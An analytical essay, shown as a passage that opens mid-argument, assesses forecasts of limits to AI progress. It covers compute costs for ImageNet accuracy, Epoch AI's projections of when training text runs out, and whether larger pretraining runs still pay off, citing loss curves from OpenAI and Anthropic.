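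They then extended the line to an error rate of 5%. The best rate in 2020 was 11.5%, and they estimated that training a model that good cost about $1 million. Reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much compute, or 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the day. They used the figure to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, not because they expected anyone to pay it, and warned that progress would stagnate without such a gain.

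The $100 billion estimate is less certain than it looks. Going from 11.5% to 5% means dividing the error by 2.3. With the first measure of compute, which has an exponent of 9, that would take 2.3<sup>9</sup>, or about 1,800, times the compute and cost about $2 billion. The published figure fits a second measure, for which Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time. That measure gave an exponent of about 14, which means about 116,000 times the compute. Even with the first measure, the confidence interval runs from about 340 times the compute to more than 100,000 times. So the data were compatible with a cost of a few hundred million dollars, which AI companies now pay for a large training run, and also with far more than any company has paid.

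In July 2022 Thompson and colleagues published a revision that drew on 1,527 papers. The best error rate had fallen to 9%, and the estimated cost of reaching 5% had fallen to $1 billion, for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the curve had been right, that estimate would have stayed the same as the field got closer to the target, but it fell by a factor of a hundred in two years.

In 2020, a commenter in an Alignment Forum thread named after the paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, complained that the first version ignored existing research on scaling. In the revision, Thompson and colleagues also replied that many such studies shrink a good model and watch it get worse, which can make scaling look better than it is. Extrapolating from small versions of NASNet, for example, suggested that a large one would reach an error rate of 6.85%, more than two points better than the record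 at the time, but no NASNet had done so. This is a reasonable defence of looking at the whole field, although their own estimate was not very stable.

How does the forecast score?

- **Named mechanism: pass.** The exponent is a quantity that anyone can estimate again, as the authors did.
- **Scope: partial pass.** The title covers all of deep learning, but the conclusion speaks of "a range of applications" and of deep learning in its current form. The evidence covers only tasks with exact right answers, and the revision explicitly excludes generative language models, where the largest gains were about to come.
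- **Timing: fail.** The paper said only that the limits would bind "soon". The magazine version would earn a partial pass, because it said that past gains pointed to a 5% error rate by 2025. By 2024 the date had moved to 2026, with 3% to follow in 2029, in a talk by co-author Gabriel Manso that Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarises.
- **Deployment economics: partial pass.** The paper priced the training but didn't ask what a better model would earn. The revision also left out the cost of running models, for lack of data, and Manso later put that at about 90% of the total. (Thompson, in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*, has since offered a way to estimate what a vision system would cost at the accuracy a business wants.)

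### How image recognition and training costs turned out

At first sight, the forecast did well. The record error rate on ImageNet was 9% in 2022, and the same model still held that record when CodeSOTA updated *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* in May 2026. No model had reached a 5% error rate by the end of 2025. Progress on this benchmark had stalled, as Thompson and colleagues had warned it might.

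But it probably didn't stall for the reason they gave. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations according to Epoch AI. That is five times the 2022 revision's estimate for reaching a 5% error rate, though only a twentieth of the 2020 estimate. If the revision was right, a company could have paid for enough computation to reach the target, but chose to spend the money on language models instead.

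The labels were a problem too. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel the test pictures in 625 of the 1,000 categories. About 4% of those pictures showed nothing that belonged in any ImageNet category, and in nearly 10% more the original label was not among the correct ones. A model that identified every picture correctly would therefore disagree with the original label on about one picture in seven, and would score worse than today's record holders. A model can get a lower error rate than that only by learning the labellers' mistakes, and there are signs that some have. Where the new annotators replaced a single wrong label with a single right one, the model with the best overall score gave the right answer only 27% of the time.

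With better labels, models may have fallen below 5% error years ago. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined a model that was right on 89.5% of pictures by the original labels. It scored 96.3% when any correct label for a picture counted, and 97.9% after experts had reviewed its remaining mistakes. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, also put the best models above 95% on improved labels, but Kisel and colleagues' corrections leave the top model at 90%. These results don't fairly test the original forecast, because looser marking would have lowered the older models' error rates too. They do suggest that the benchmark stopped being a useful measure of progress before the money for better models ran out.

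The cost forecast fared worse. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train leading language models grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates from 45 leading models that the cost of a final training run rose more slowly, 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive run cost less than $1 million a decade ago and hundreds of millions by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

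Thompson and colleagues' figures imply that a dollar buys about 10<sup>17</sup> operations. At that price, training Grok 4 would have cost $5 billion, several times more than any run on Poleg's chart. Part of the gap arises because Thompson and colleagues used the price of renting chips, while Poleg counts hardware wear and energy. Thompson and colleagues also assumed that the price of compute would stay fixed, but it fell.

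A more basic difficulty with marking this forecast is that almost any outcome fits it. According to the magazine version, researchers would have to adapt how they do deep learning or face much slower progress. If progress continues, the field has adapted, and if it doesn't, the warning was correct. The forecast seems to leave out only the possibility that companies would simply spend much more, which is largely what they did.

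### What a handful of cases can prove

The four tests still need to be validated, because they come from only seven forecasts whose outcomes were already known. With so few cases, it is easy to find meaningless patterns.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much passing a test can prove. It is the share of successful forecasts that pass the test divided by the share of failed forecasts that pass it. When a forecast passes, a reader multiplies their earlier odds that it will succeed by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1.

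Suppose that 3 of 3 successful forecasts named a mechanism, and so did 2 of 3 failed ones. These counts are illustrative, since the real record has only one clear success. Three cases are too few to conclude that successful forecasts always name a mechanism, so statisticians often smooth such counts by adding to each group one imaginary forecast that names a mechanism and one that doesn't. The shares that name a mechanism become 4/5 and 3/5, and their ratio is about 1.3. For a reader who gave a stall forecast a 20% chance of being right (odds of 1 to 4), learning that it names a mechanism would raise that only slightly, to 25% (odds of 1 to 3).

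The pattern could also be luck. Five of these six imaginary forecasts name a mechanism. If naming one had nothing to do with being right, the sixth would still be a failure half the time. More cases with the same pattern would make luck less likely, but they wouldn't make the test much stronger. If 30 of 30 successes and 20 of 30 failures named a mechanism, the smoothed ratio would still be only about 1.5, because most of the failures would pass too.

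The four tests aren't independent, because someone who has measured a mechanism is more likely to have worked out a date and a cost as well. Each later pass therefore adds less than the first, and passing all four would raise a 20% chance to less than the 44% or so that four independent tests with a ratio of 4/3 each would give.

Hindsight weakens the evidence further. If you checked six past forecasts, three right and three wrong, for twenty features unrelated to accuracy, each present or absent at random, there would be a 47% chance that at least one feature separated the right forecasts from the wrong ones perfectly. Nobody drew up a list of twenty features here, but anyone who reads old forecasts knowing how they ended is doing something similar without keeping count. This problem affects the economics test most, since much of the reason for including it is a single case, ALPAC. Hindsight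 can also bias the scoring, because it is easier to call a forecast's scope too broad when you know that the forecast failed.

The tests are still useful for sorting claims by how checkable they are. When a forecast passes on mechanism and timing, readers know what to measure and when to give up on it. A forecast that fails on both may be true, but nobody will be able to tell until long after it matters. This use doesn't depend on the seven cases, and it seems to me the better reason to apply the tests. We won't know how well they predict until someone scores a good number of forecasts in advance and waits to see how they turn out.

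### What would have to replace the limited input?

A forecast can also pass all four tests and still mislead. Suppose someone in 2018 had measured how fast people can label photographs, limited the forecast to image recognition, predicted a stall by 2022 and shown that customers wouldn't pay for the extra labels. Even if the shortage of labels was real, the forecast would have failed, because developers then began training image models on pictures from the web that already had captions, so nobody had to label them by hand.

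No test can require a forecaster to foresee an invention, but we can also ask what would have to replace the limited input. A useful answer includes a possible substitute and how much of it developers would need.

Thompson and colleagues did well on the second part. In their 2022 revision, they calculated that a 5% error rate would take 567 times as much compute, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. They also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would take a little over eight years to provide that gain, so a reader could see that something else would have to contribute.

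They were less successful in judging the candidate substitutes. They considered specialised chips, smaller networks and hybrids with expert knowledge, and doubted that even a combination would be enough. In 2021 they also discussed training a single system on many kinds of data and using it many times over, but thought this was far from working because image models did much worse when the pictures changed even slightly. General-purpose language models now work in roughly this way, so thousands of different uses can share the cost of one training run.

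Epoch AI's analysis of how long training runs can get handles the question better. The time that leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and there are economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On that trend, developers would reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute could grow more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI also notes that developers could compensate by training on more chips, either by building their clusters faster or by spreading a run across several of them. To make up the whole loss, the computing power of those chips would have to grow an extra 1.4-fold a year.

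## The claim that training data is running out

The training sets of language models are growing much faster than the finite stock of human-written text. If this continues, a single training run will eventually use all the text worth using. The best-known forecasts of when that will happen come from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. A revision with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the most likely year to 2028.

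### From the size of the web to a date

The revision starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds about 510 trillion tokens, of which 10% to 40% are good enough to train on. Developers can train on the same text several times, which is roughly equivalent to having up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the text is usable and each token counts three times, for example, the total is 306 trillion tokens. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

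They averaged two projections of how training sets would grow. One extends the historical trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. The other estimates the size of training sets from compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens takes *C* = 6*ND* operations. Under the scaling law they used, a fixed amount of compute gives the best result at about 20 tokens per parameter, so *N* = *D*/20 and *D* = √(20*C*/6). A run of 5×10<sup>28</sup> operations, which they expected in 2028, would use about 410 trillion tokens, or roughly the whole stock by then.

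A simpler calculation gives nearly the same date. If a training set of *D* tokens grows *g*-fold every year, it reaches a stock of *S* tokens after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(*g*).

Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, used 15 trillion tokens. With a stock of 300 trillion and growth of 2.5-fold a year, *t* is ln(20)/ln(2.5), or about 3.3 years, which gives a date in the summer of 2027. Epoch's 300 trillion already includes an allowance for training on the same tokens more than once. Assuming that developers could usefully train on each of those tokens four times would raise *t* to about 4.8 years, but it would count the benefit of repetition twice.

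Extra text would also delay the date only slightly. By the formula, multiplying the stock by *k* adds ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years, so at this growth rate doubling the stock adds nine months and multiplying it by ten adds two and a half years. Semafor quoted Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying that the data on the internet grows about 7% a year, so new writing would postpone the date by only three months.

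Later models have kept to the forecast, as far as outsiders can tell. Alibaba's Qwen3, released a year after Llama 3, used 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many. If training sets kept growing at that rate, they would reach the size of the entire stock in the autumn of 2027. Epoch AI also publishes a faster estimate of the trend, 3.7-fold a year, which would move the date to about the end of 2026. Its list of models includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, with a training set of 150 trillion tokens, half the entire stock. A smaller version released on the same day has 23 trillion, so the larger number may be a rough estimate.

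OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. A company could therefore use up the public text without outsiders knowing.

Training data may already have run out. Developers often *overtrain*, training a smaller model on more text than the recommended 20-to-1 ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text would last until 2027 if developers used five times the recommended ratio, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han write that leading models are now overtrained by up to a hundredfold. At that ratio, a pretraining run with as much compute as was used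 for Grok 4, the largest known model, would take about 400 trillion tokens. Since pretraining loss was still falling in November 2026, either the largest models are less overtrained than that or their developers have found something else to train on.

### Why the date moved by four years

| | 2022 version | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | About 9 trillion words of high-quality text | About 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition |
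| Largest training set | About 2 trillion words | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Growth of training sets | About 1.7-fold a year | About 2.4-fold a year |
| When developers use it all | Most likely 2024, probably before 2026 | Most likely 2028, with an 80% chance of 2026 to 2032 |

Villalobos and colleagues describe the change as a move from 2024 to 2028, though it is about two years when measured from the 2022 paper's more cautious "before 2026". In 2022 they had assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half books, scientific papers and other edited writing. Because edited writing is scarce, this limited their estimate of the stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than edited collections, which made the estimate five times as large. The finding that models can learn from the same text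 several times multiplied it by another two to five.

Epoch's estimate of the stock of text rose about thirtyfold in two years. If the amount of data used for training grows 2.5-fold a year, correcting an error of that size delays the projected date of exhaustion by only 3.7 years. Critics who think Epoch has again overlooked most of the world's text may be right, but the stock would have to be about 9,500 times as large as Epoch now estimates to delay the date by ten years.

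News reports lagged behind the changing estimates. In April 2024 Semafor reported that, according to that year's AI Index, AI companies would run out of text within months. Epoch, whose estimates the index relied on, was already preparing the revision. By June Fortune (2024) reported a range of two to eight years. The 2026 edition of the index still uses the 2024 range, and adds that leading researchers have declared the supply of good human text exhausted, which they call "peak data".

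Even then, developers could make models larger while keeping the text the same. In the scaling law, one part of the loss shrinks as the model grows and another only as the training set grows, so enlarging the model alone lowers the loss until mostly the second part is left. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this could provide gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the loss levelled off. Compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. A fixed supply of text therefore does limit pretraining, but developers would reach that limit some years after they ran out of new text.

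### Training on the same text again

One pass through a training set is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much additional epochs help. One of the largest, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

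*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fits a formula in which *U* tokens, repeated *R* more times after the first epoch, are worth *U* + 15*U*(1 − e<sup>−*R*/15</sup>) fresh tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. Endless repetition would therefore postpone the exhaustion date by only three years compared with using all the text once, and Epoch's forecast already includes between nine and 21 months of that delay because it allows for some repetition.

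The formula may also overestimate the value of repeating data, because it implies that another epoch never makes a model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models with 300 million parameters that were trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. After enough epochs, their loss on unseen text began to rise. This is *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, but they left most of the affected runs out when they fitted the formula because they expected that better training methods could prevent it.

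*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly, by finding how much fresh text would have brought the same model to the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about five epochs. By that measure, five epochs are worth three epochs of fresh text, compared with 4.5 under the older formula. This difference amounts to only about five months in the exhaustion formula.

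More important for the wall claim, the best number of epochs on a fixed text falls as models grow. It fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For half a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, any further compute makes the result worse, whether it goes to a larger model, more epochs or both. Heavily overtrained models do better with repetition. At 300 tokens per parameter, repeated text keeps at least half its value for about ten epochs.

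All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the numbers may not hold for commercial models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text than ordinary models, and many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that a small trial can mislead even with the right mixture of sources, because a source used once in the trial may be repeated many times in the full run. Accidental duplicates also matter. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that repeating part of a training set does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, not the highest.

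### Text written by models

If training sets keep growing 2.5-fold a year after they reach 300 trillion tokens, the next year's set will need another 450 trillion. Hiring people to write that much isn't feasible. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people writing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. By contrast, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, roughly a tenth of the 450 trillion needed.

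The best-known objection to *synthetic data*, meaning text generated by models, is *model collapse*. When each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes steadily more uniform and less like human writing. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one human document out of a thousand, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any model after that. Developers can prevent this loss by keeping the human documents in every generation's training set.

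According to Stanford HAI, earlier editions of the AI Index described research in which model performance collapsed when synthetic text replaced human text, and then research in which it didn't collapse as long as some human text stayed in the mix. This suggests that collapse is a risk of using synthetic data carelessly and doesn't mean that synthetic data must fail.

It is harder to say whether synthetic text adds anything. According to the 2026 edition, mixtures of human and synthetic text can make training five to ten times as fast, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text. This helps a developer who is short of compute much more than one who has plenty of compute but has run out of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) puts repeated text, paraphrases and text from *distillation* (learning from another model's output) into one scaling law,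 and finds that their value levels off as developers use more compute on them.

Mathematics, programming and games are the main exceptions, because a program can check results in these fields more reliably than anyone can check a history essay. Developers can discard the proofs and code that fail the check and train on the rest. The check adds information that the model didn't have. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data.

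Synthetic text is also mixing with human text online, whether or not developers want it. Research by the company Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, suggests that models have written more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025, so the stock of human text is probably growing more slowly than the web.

### Pictures, private messages and computer code

Epoch's 2024 revision of its 2022 paper concludes that images and video are not plentiful enough to prevent a data shortage. The 2022 paper put the number of images online at between 8 and 23 trillion, and the revision counts each image as about 30 tokens. That gives 240 to 690 trillion tokens, which would postpone the shortage by roughly eight to sixteen months even if image tokens were as useful for training as tokens of good text. Scientific data such as genome sequences could be far more plentiful, but it is unclear how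 much a language model would learn from them.

Private text exists in similar quantities. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. It would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and since competing companies control the platforms, no single developer could get all of it. Companies have begun paying for smaller collections instead, as Amazon did when it licensed articles from the New York Times in May 2025.

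Computer code can substitute for some of the scarce text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, adding Python programs to English text doubled the effective amount of data, even when the tests contained only ordinary language. If the amount of training data used grows 2.5-fold a year, that doubling would cover about nine months of growth, although most developers already train on code.

For many languages, the shortage has arrived before 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a filtered web collection in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian contains on the order of 100 million tokens. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts even Chinese at just 1.3% of web content, which would be about 7 trillion tokens on Epoch's estimate of the web, before any filtering. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Models learn a good deal about one language from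 text in another, so a shortage of Chinese text limits a Chinese model less strictly than these numbers suggest.

### Better filters, or none

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known public training set, contains 3.8 trillion tokens filtered from a pool of 240 trillion. If larger models could make use of the rest, the data shortage would be much less severe.

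Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this at small scale. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the unfiltered pool, made five filtered versions of it and trained models of several sizes on each for many epochs. Small models did best on filtered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filters. The larger models even benefited from extra web pages with the words in random order, apparently because they could still learn which words occur together.

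Mohri and colleagues predict that the full pool of unfiltered web text will become the better choice at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, which is 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4 and 20 times the level at which Epoch expects the filtered text to run out. If compute grows fivefold a year, the unfiltered text would become useful almost two years after developers needed it. Using all of the web instead of 10% to 40% would then add one to two and a half years. The prediction extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, so the date could easily be wrong. A developer who has run out of good text might also accept worse text sooner.

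Other experiments support a middle course. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that ten epochs on a strictly filtered set can beat one epoch on a set ten times as large. But *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a larger collection of slightly worse text consistently beats repeating a narrow selection of the best, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* also predicts that moderate filtering will do better than either extreme. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a developer with little compute can't use much text and should choose the best of it, while a developer with more compute should be less selective.

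Stanford HAI is more hopeful about data selection. It cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with about a ninetieth of Grok 4's parameters. It says the model achieves comparable results on several benchmarks thanks to careful pruning and removal of duplicates. This somewhat overstates the smaller model's performance. On the mathematics contest that the AI Index charts, Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%.

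### How much of past progress came from data

Patel and Han tried to separate the contribution of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public training set, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and training set, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations per run. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they could not simply compare losses between models that had learned from different text.

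At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in models was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new training set helped an old model about as much as it helped a new one. Patel and Han don't conclude that research on models mattered little, because much of it made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

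The small scale also limits the data result. Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute, and Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which can train on more poor text without harm. They also don't discuss whether their own models were short of text. By Epoch's formula, a run of 10<sup>19</sup> operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText had about 9 billion in 2019. If they trained near the recommended ratio, none of their models was short of text, and the 12-fold gain would have come from better text rather than more of it.

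This makes their warning more relevant, if anything. They write that if synthetic data turns out to add little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because nobody is producing another internet and selecting data from a fixed one can only help so much. They add that they have no active reason to expect this, and they didn't test synthetic data. They also mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on training sets, since that work consists largely of trying a new selection and measuring the result.

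### Scoring the claim

The forecast meets the mechanism criterion because it compares two quantities that anyone can estimate again, the stock of text and the size of training sets, although company secrecy now makes the second much harder to check. It also meets the timing criterion because Epoch gave an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. If the largest models are still training mainly on fresh human text in 2033, the forecast will have been wrong.

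On scope, Villalobos and colleagues pass because they forecast the exhaustion of public human text and say explicitly that progress needn't stop there. They expect new methods to be necessary after 2030 and think developers will probably find them. The popular version, in which AI stops improving because the text runs out, fails because it is a forecast about the whole field based on evidence about one input to one stage of training.

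Villalobos and colleagues partly accounted for deployment economics. They modelled how the cost of running a model affects how much text developers will use, and they estimated the price of human writing. But they did not estimate what extra data would be worth to a company that had run out, which would show how much it could afford to pay for licences, specialists or synthetic text.

Among past forecasts, the popular claim most resembles Piekniewski's from 2018, which failed after developers moved from hand-labelled pictures to text that needed no labels. Epoch's forecast is much better made than his because it has a measured stock of data, a date and a narrower conclusion, but a switch to another kind of data could make it just as unimportant.

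One difference from 2018 supports the wall claim. The substitute then already existed in vast quantities, and developers only had to start using it. Most of today's candidate substitutes would each extend the supply by between a few months and three years at current growth. Only synthetic data could grow as fast as demand, and so far it works reliably only where a program can check the answer. Developers will therefore probably use up good human text around when Epoch forecast, and pretraining may well improve more slowly afterwards, most of all in subjects where nobody can easily check a model's work.

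## The claim that pretraining no longer pays

The second wall claim is that larger pretraining runs are no longer worth the money, even for a developer with plenty of text. It spread in November 2024, when several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next big model had disappointed people inside the company. Outsiders couldn't check the claim because the leading laboratories treated their pretraining losses as trade secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026.

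### Why returns shrink even when nothing is wrong

Researchers often write the scaling law for compute as

*L* = *E* + *A*·*C*<sup>−*a*</sup>,

where *L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer spends, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss. Researchers estimate *A* and *a* from a series of smaller training runs.

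If *a* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.891, cutting it by about 11%. If *E* is 1 and the reducible loss also starts at 1, three tenfold increases in compute lower the total loss from 2.00 to 1.89, then 1.79, then 1.71, a drop of less than 15% for a thousand times the compute. Halving the reducible loss would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute.

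How much extra compute reduces the loss depends heavily on the exponent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated it at about 0.05, using a formula with no irreducible loss. A 2022 DeepMind study that included irreducible loss implies an exponent of about 0.15, which means ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%.

Customers pay for a model that can do more, not for a lower loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law also describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of a model's accuracy. A score of 6% then rises to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. The gains are 19, 25, 21 and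 13 points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although the same law holds throughout. A smaller gain than last time is therefore poor evidence that the underlying trend has changed.

"Pretraining no longer pays" could mean only that returns are shrinking as the formula implies. They are, but they were also shrinking that way when GPT-4 succeeded.

The claim could also mean that the scaling law no longer holds, with new models having a higher loss than the fit to older models predicts. Checking this requires each model's loss and compute.

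The scaling law may instead hold while the next step costs more than anyone would gain from it, which depends on prices and customers. Someone who believes this should wait for cheaper chips or better methods and then continue, while someone who thinks the law has broken should stop building large clusters for pretraining.

### Orion

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that the improvement from GPT-4 to OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its sources were employees who had used or tested the model. Orion was better at language tasks, but some researchers thought it wasn't reliably better at others, such as coding. It also cost more to run. The article blamed the smaller improvement on a dwindling supply of good text, and said OpenAI had trained Orion partly on the output of its older models, which might make Orion resemble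 them.

A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest Claude model was late.

None of these articles reported a loss, so readers couldn't tell whether the scaling law had broken or returns were shrinking as it predicts. Some of the details fit shrinking returns quite well. The employees were comparing the step from GPT-4 to Orion with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used nearly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, whereas Orion used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, the step to GPT-4 would cut the reducible loss by 19% and the step to Orion by 11%.

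The Information also reported that Sam Altman had told staff that Orion was already about as good as GPT-4 when only 20% of its training was done. This sounds like a promise of great things to come, but with the same exponent the remaining training, which multiplies the compute by five, would cut the reducible loss by only another 8%. (The loss within a single run doesn't follow the law exactly, so this is a rough guide.)

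The most damaging remark came from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to establish scaling. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder and discovery". In December, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. He spoke as an insider, but he had also left OpenAI that year to start a company that, he told Reuters, was working on an alternative approach.

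Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the podcaster Lex Fridman that researchers had found a way past each barrier people had announced over the years, and that scaling would probably continue. He conceded that nobody could explain why scaling worked. Both men ran companies whose investors were funding further scaling, and neither published loss figures for his models. Altman's reply could also be true even if the reports were right that pretraining had stalled, because AI could keep improving through reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI had released in September.

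### GPT-4.5 and its price

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had tried it early, found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to.

GPT-4.5 did do better on factual recall than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. It answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. But it scored only 37% on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%.

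GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. For a customer who used equal amounts of input and output, GPT-4.5 was 18 times as expensive. In April OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. It pointed developers to GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8 and which OpenAI described as similar or better on many tasks.

The best evidence for the economic version of the claim is that, in early 2025, a developer could gain much more by adding reinforcement learning to an existing model than by pretraining a larger one. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4.5 scored 137 to GPT-4o's 127, so more pretraining still helped. But the reasoning model o3 reached 149 with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

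### What the loss curves show

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants developers to use the loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on limits, and he accepted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own curve, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Jared Kaplan, of the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

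The figures below come from two news reports on the publications, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models on different text, so only the changes within each series can be compared, not the levels.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
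| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 0.237 |
| Unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 | Unreleased (November 2026) | 0.225 |

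GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%. The figure is 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for OpenAI's unreleased model. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though these gains in probability look modest.

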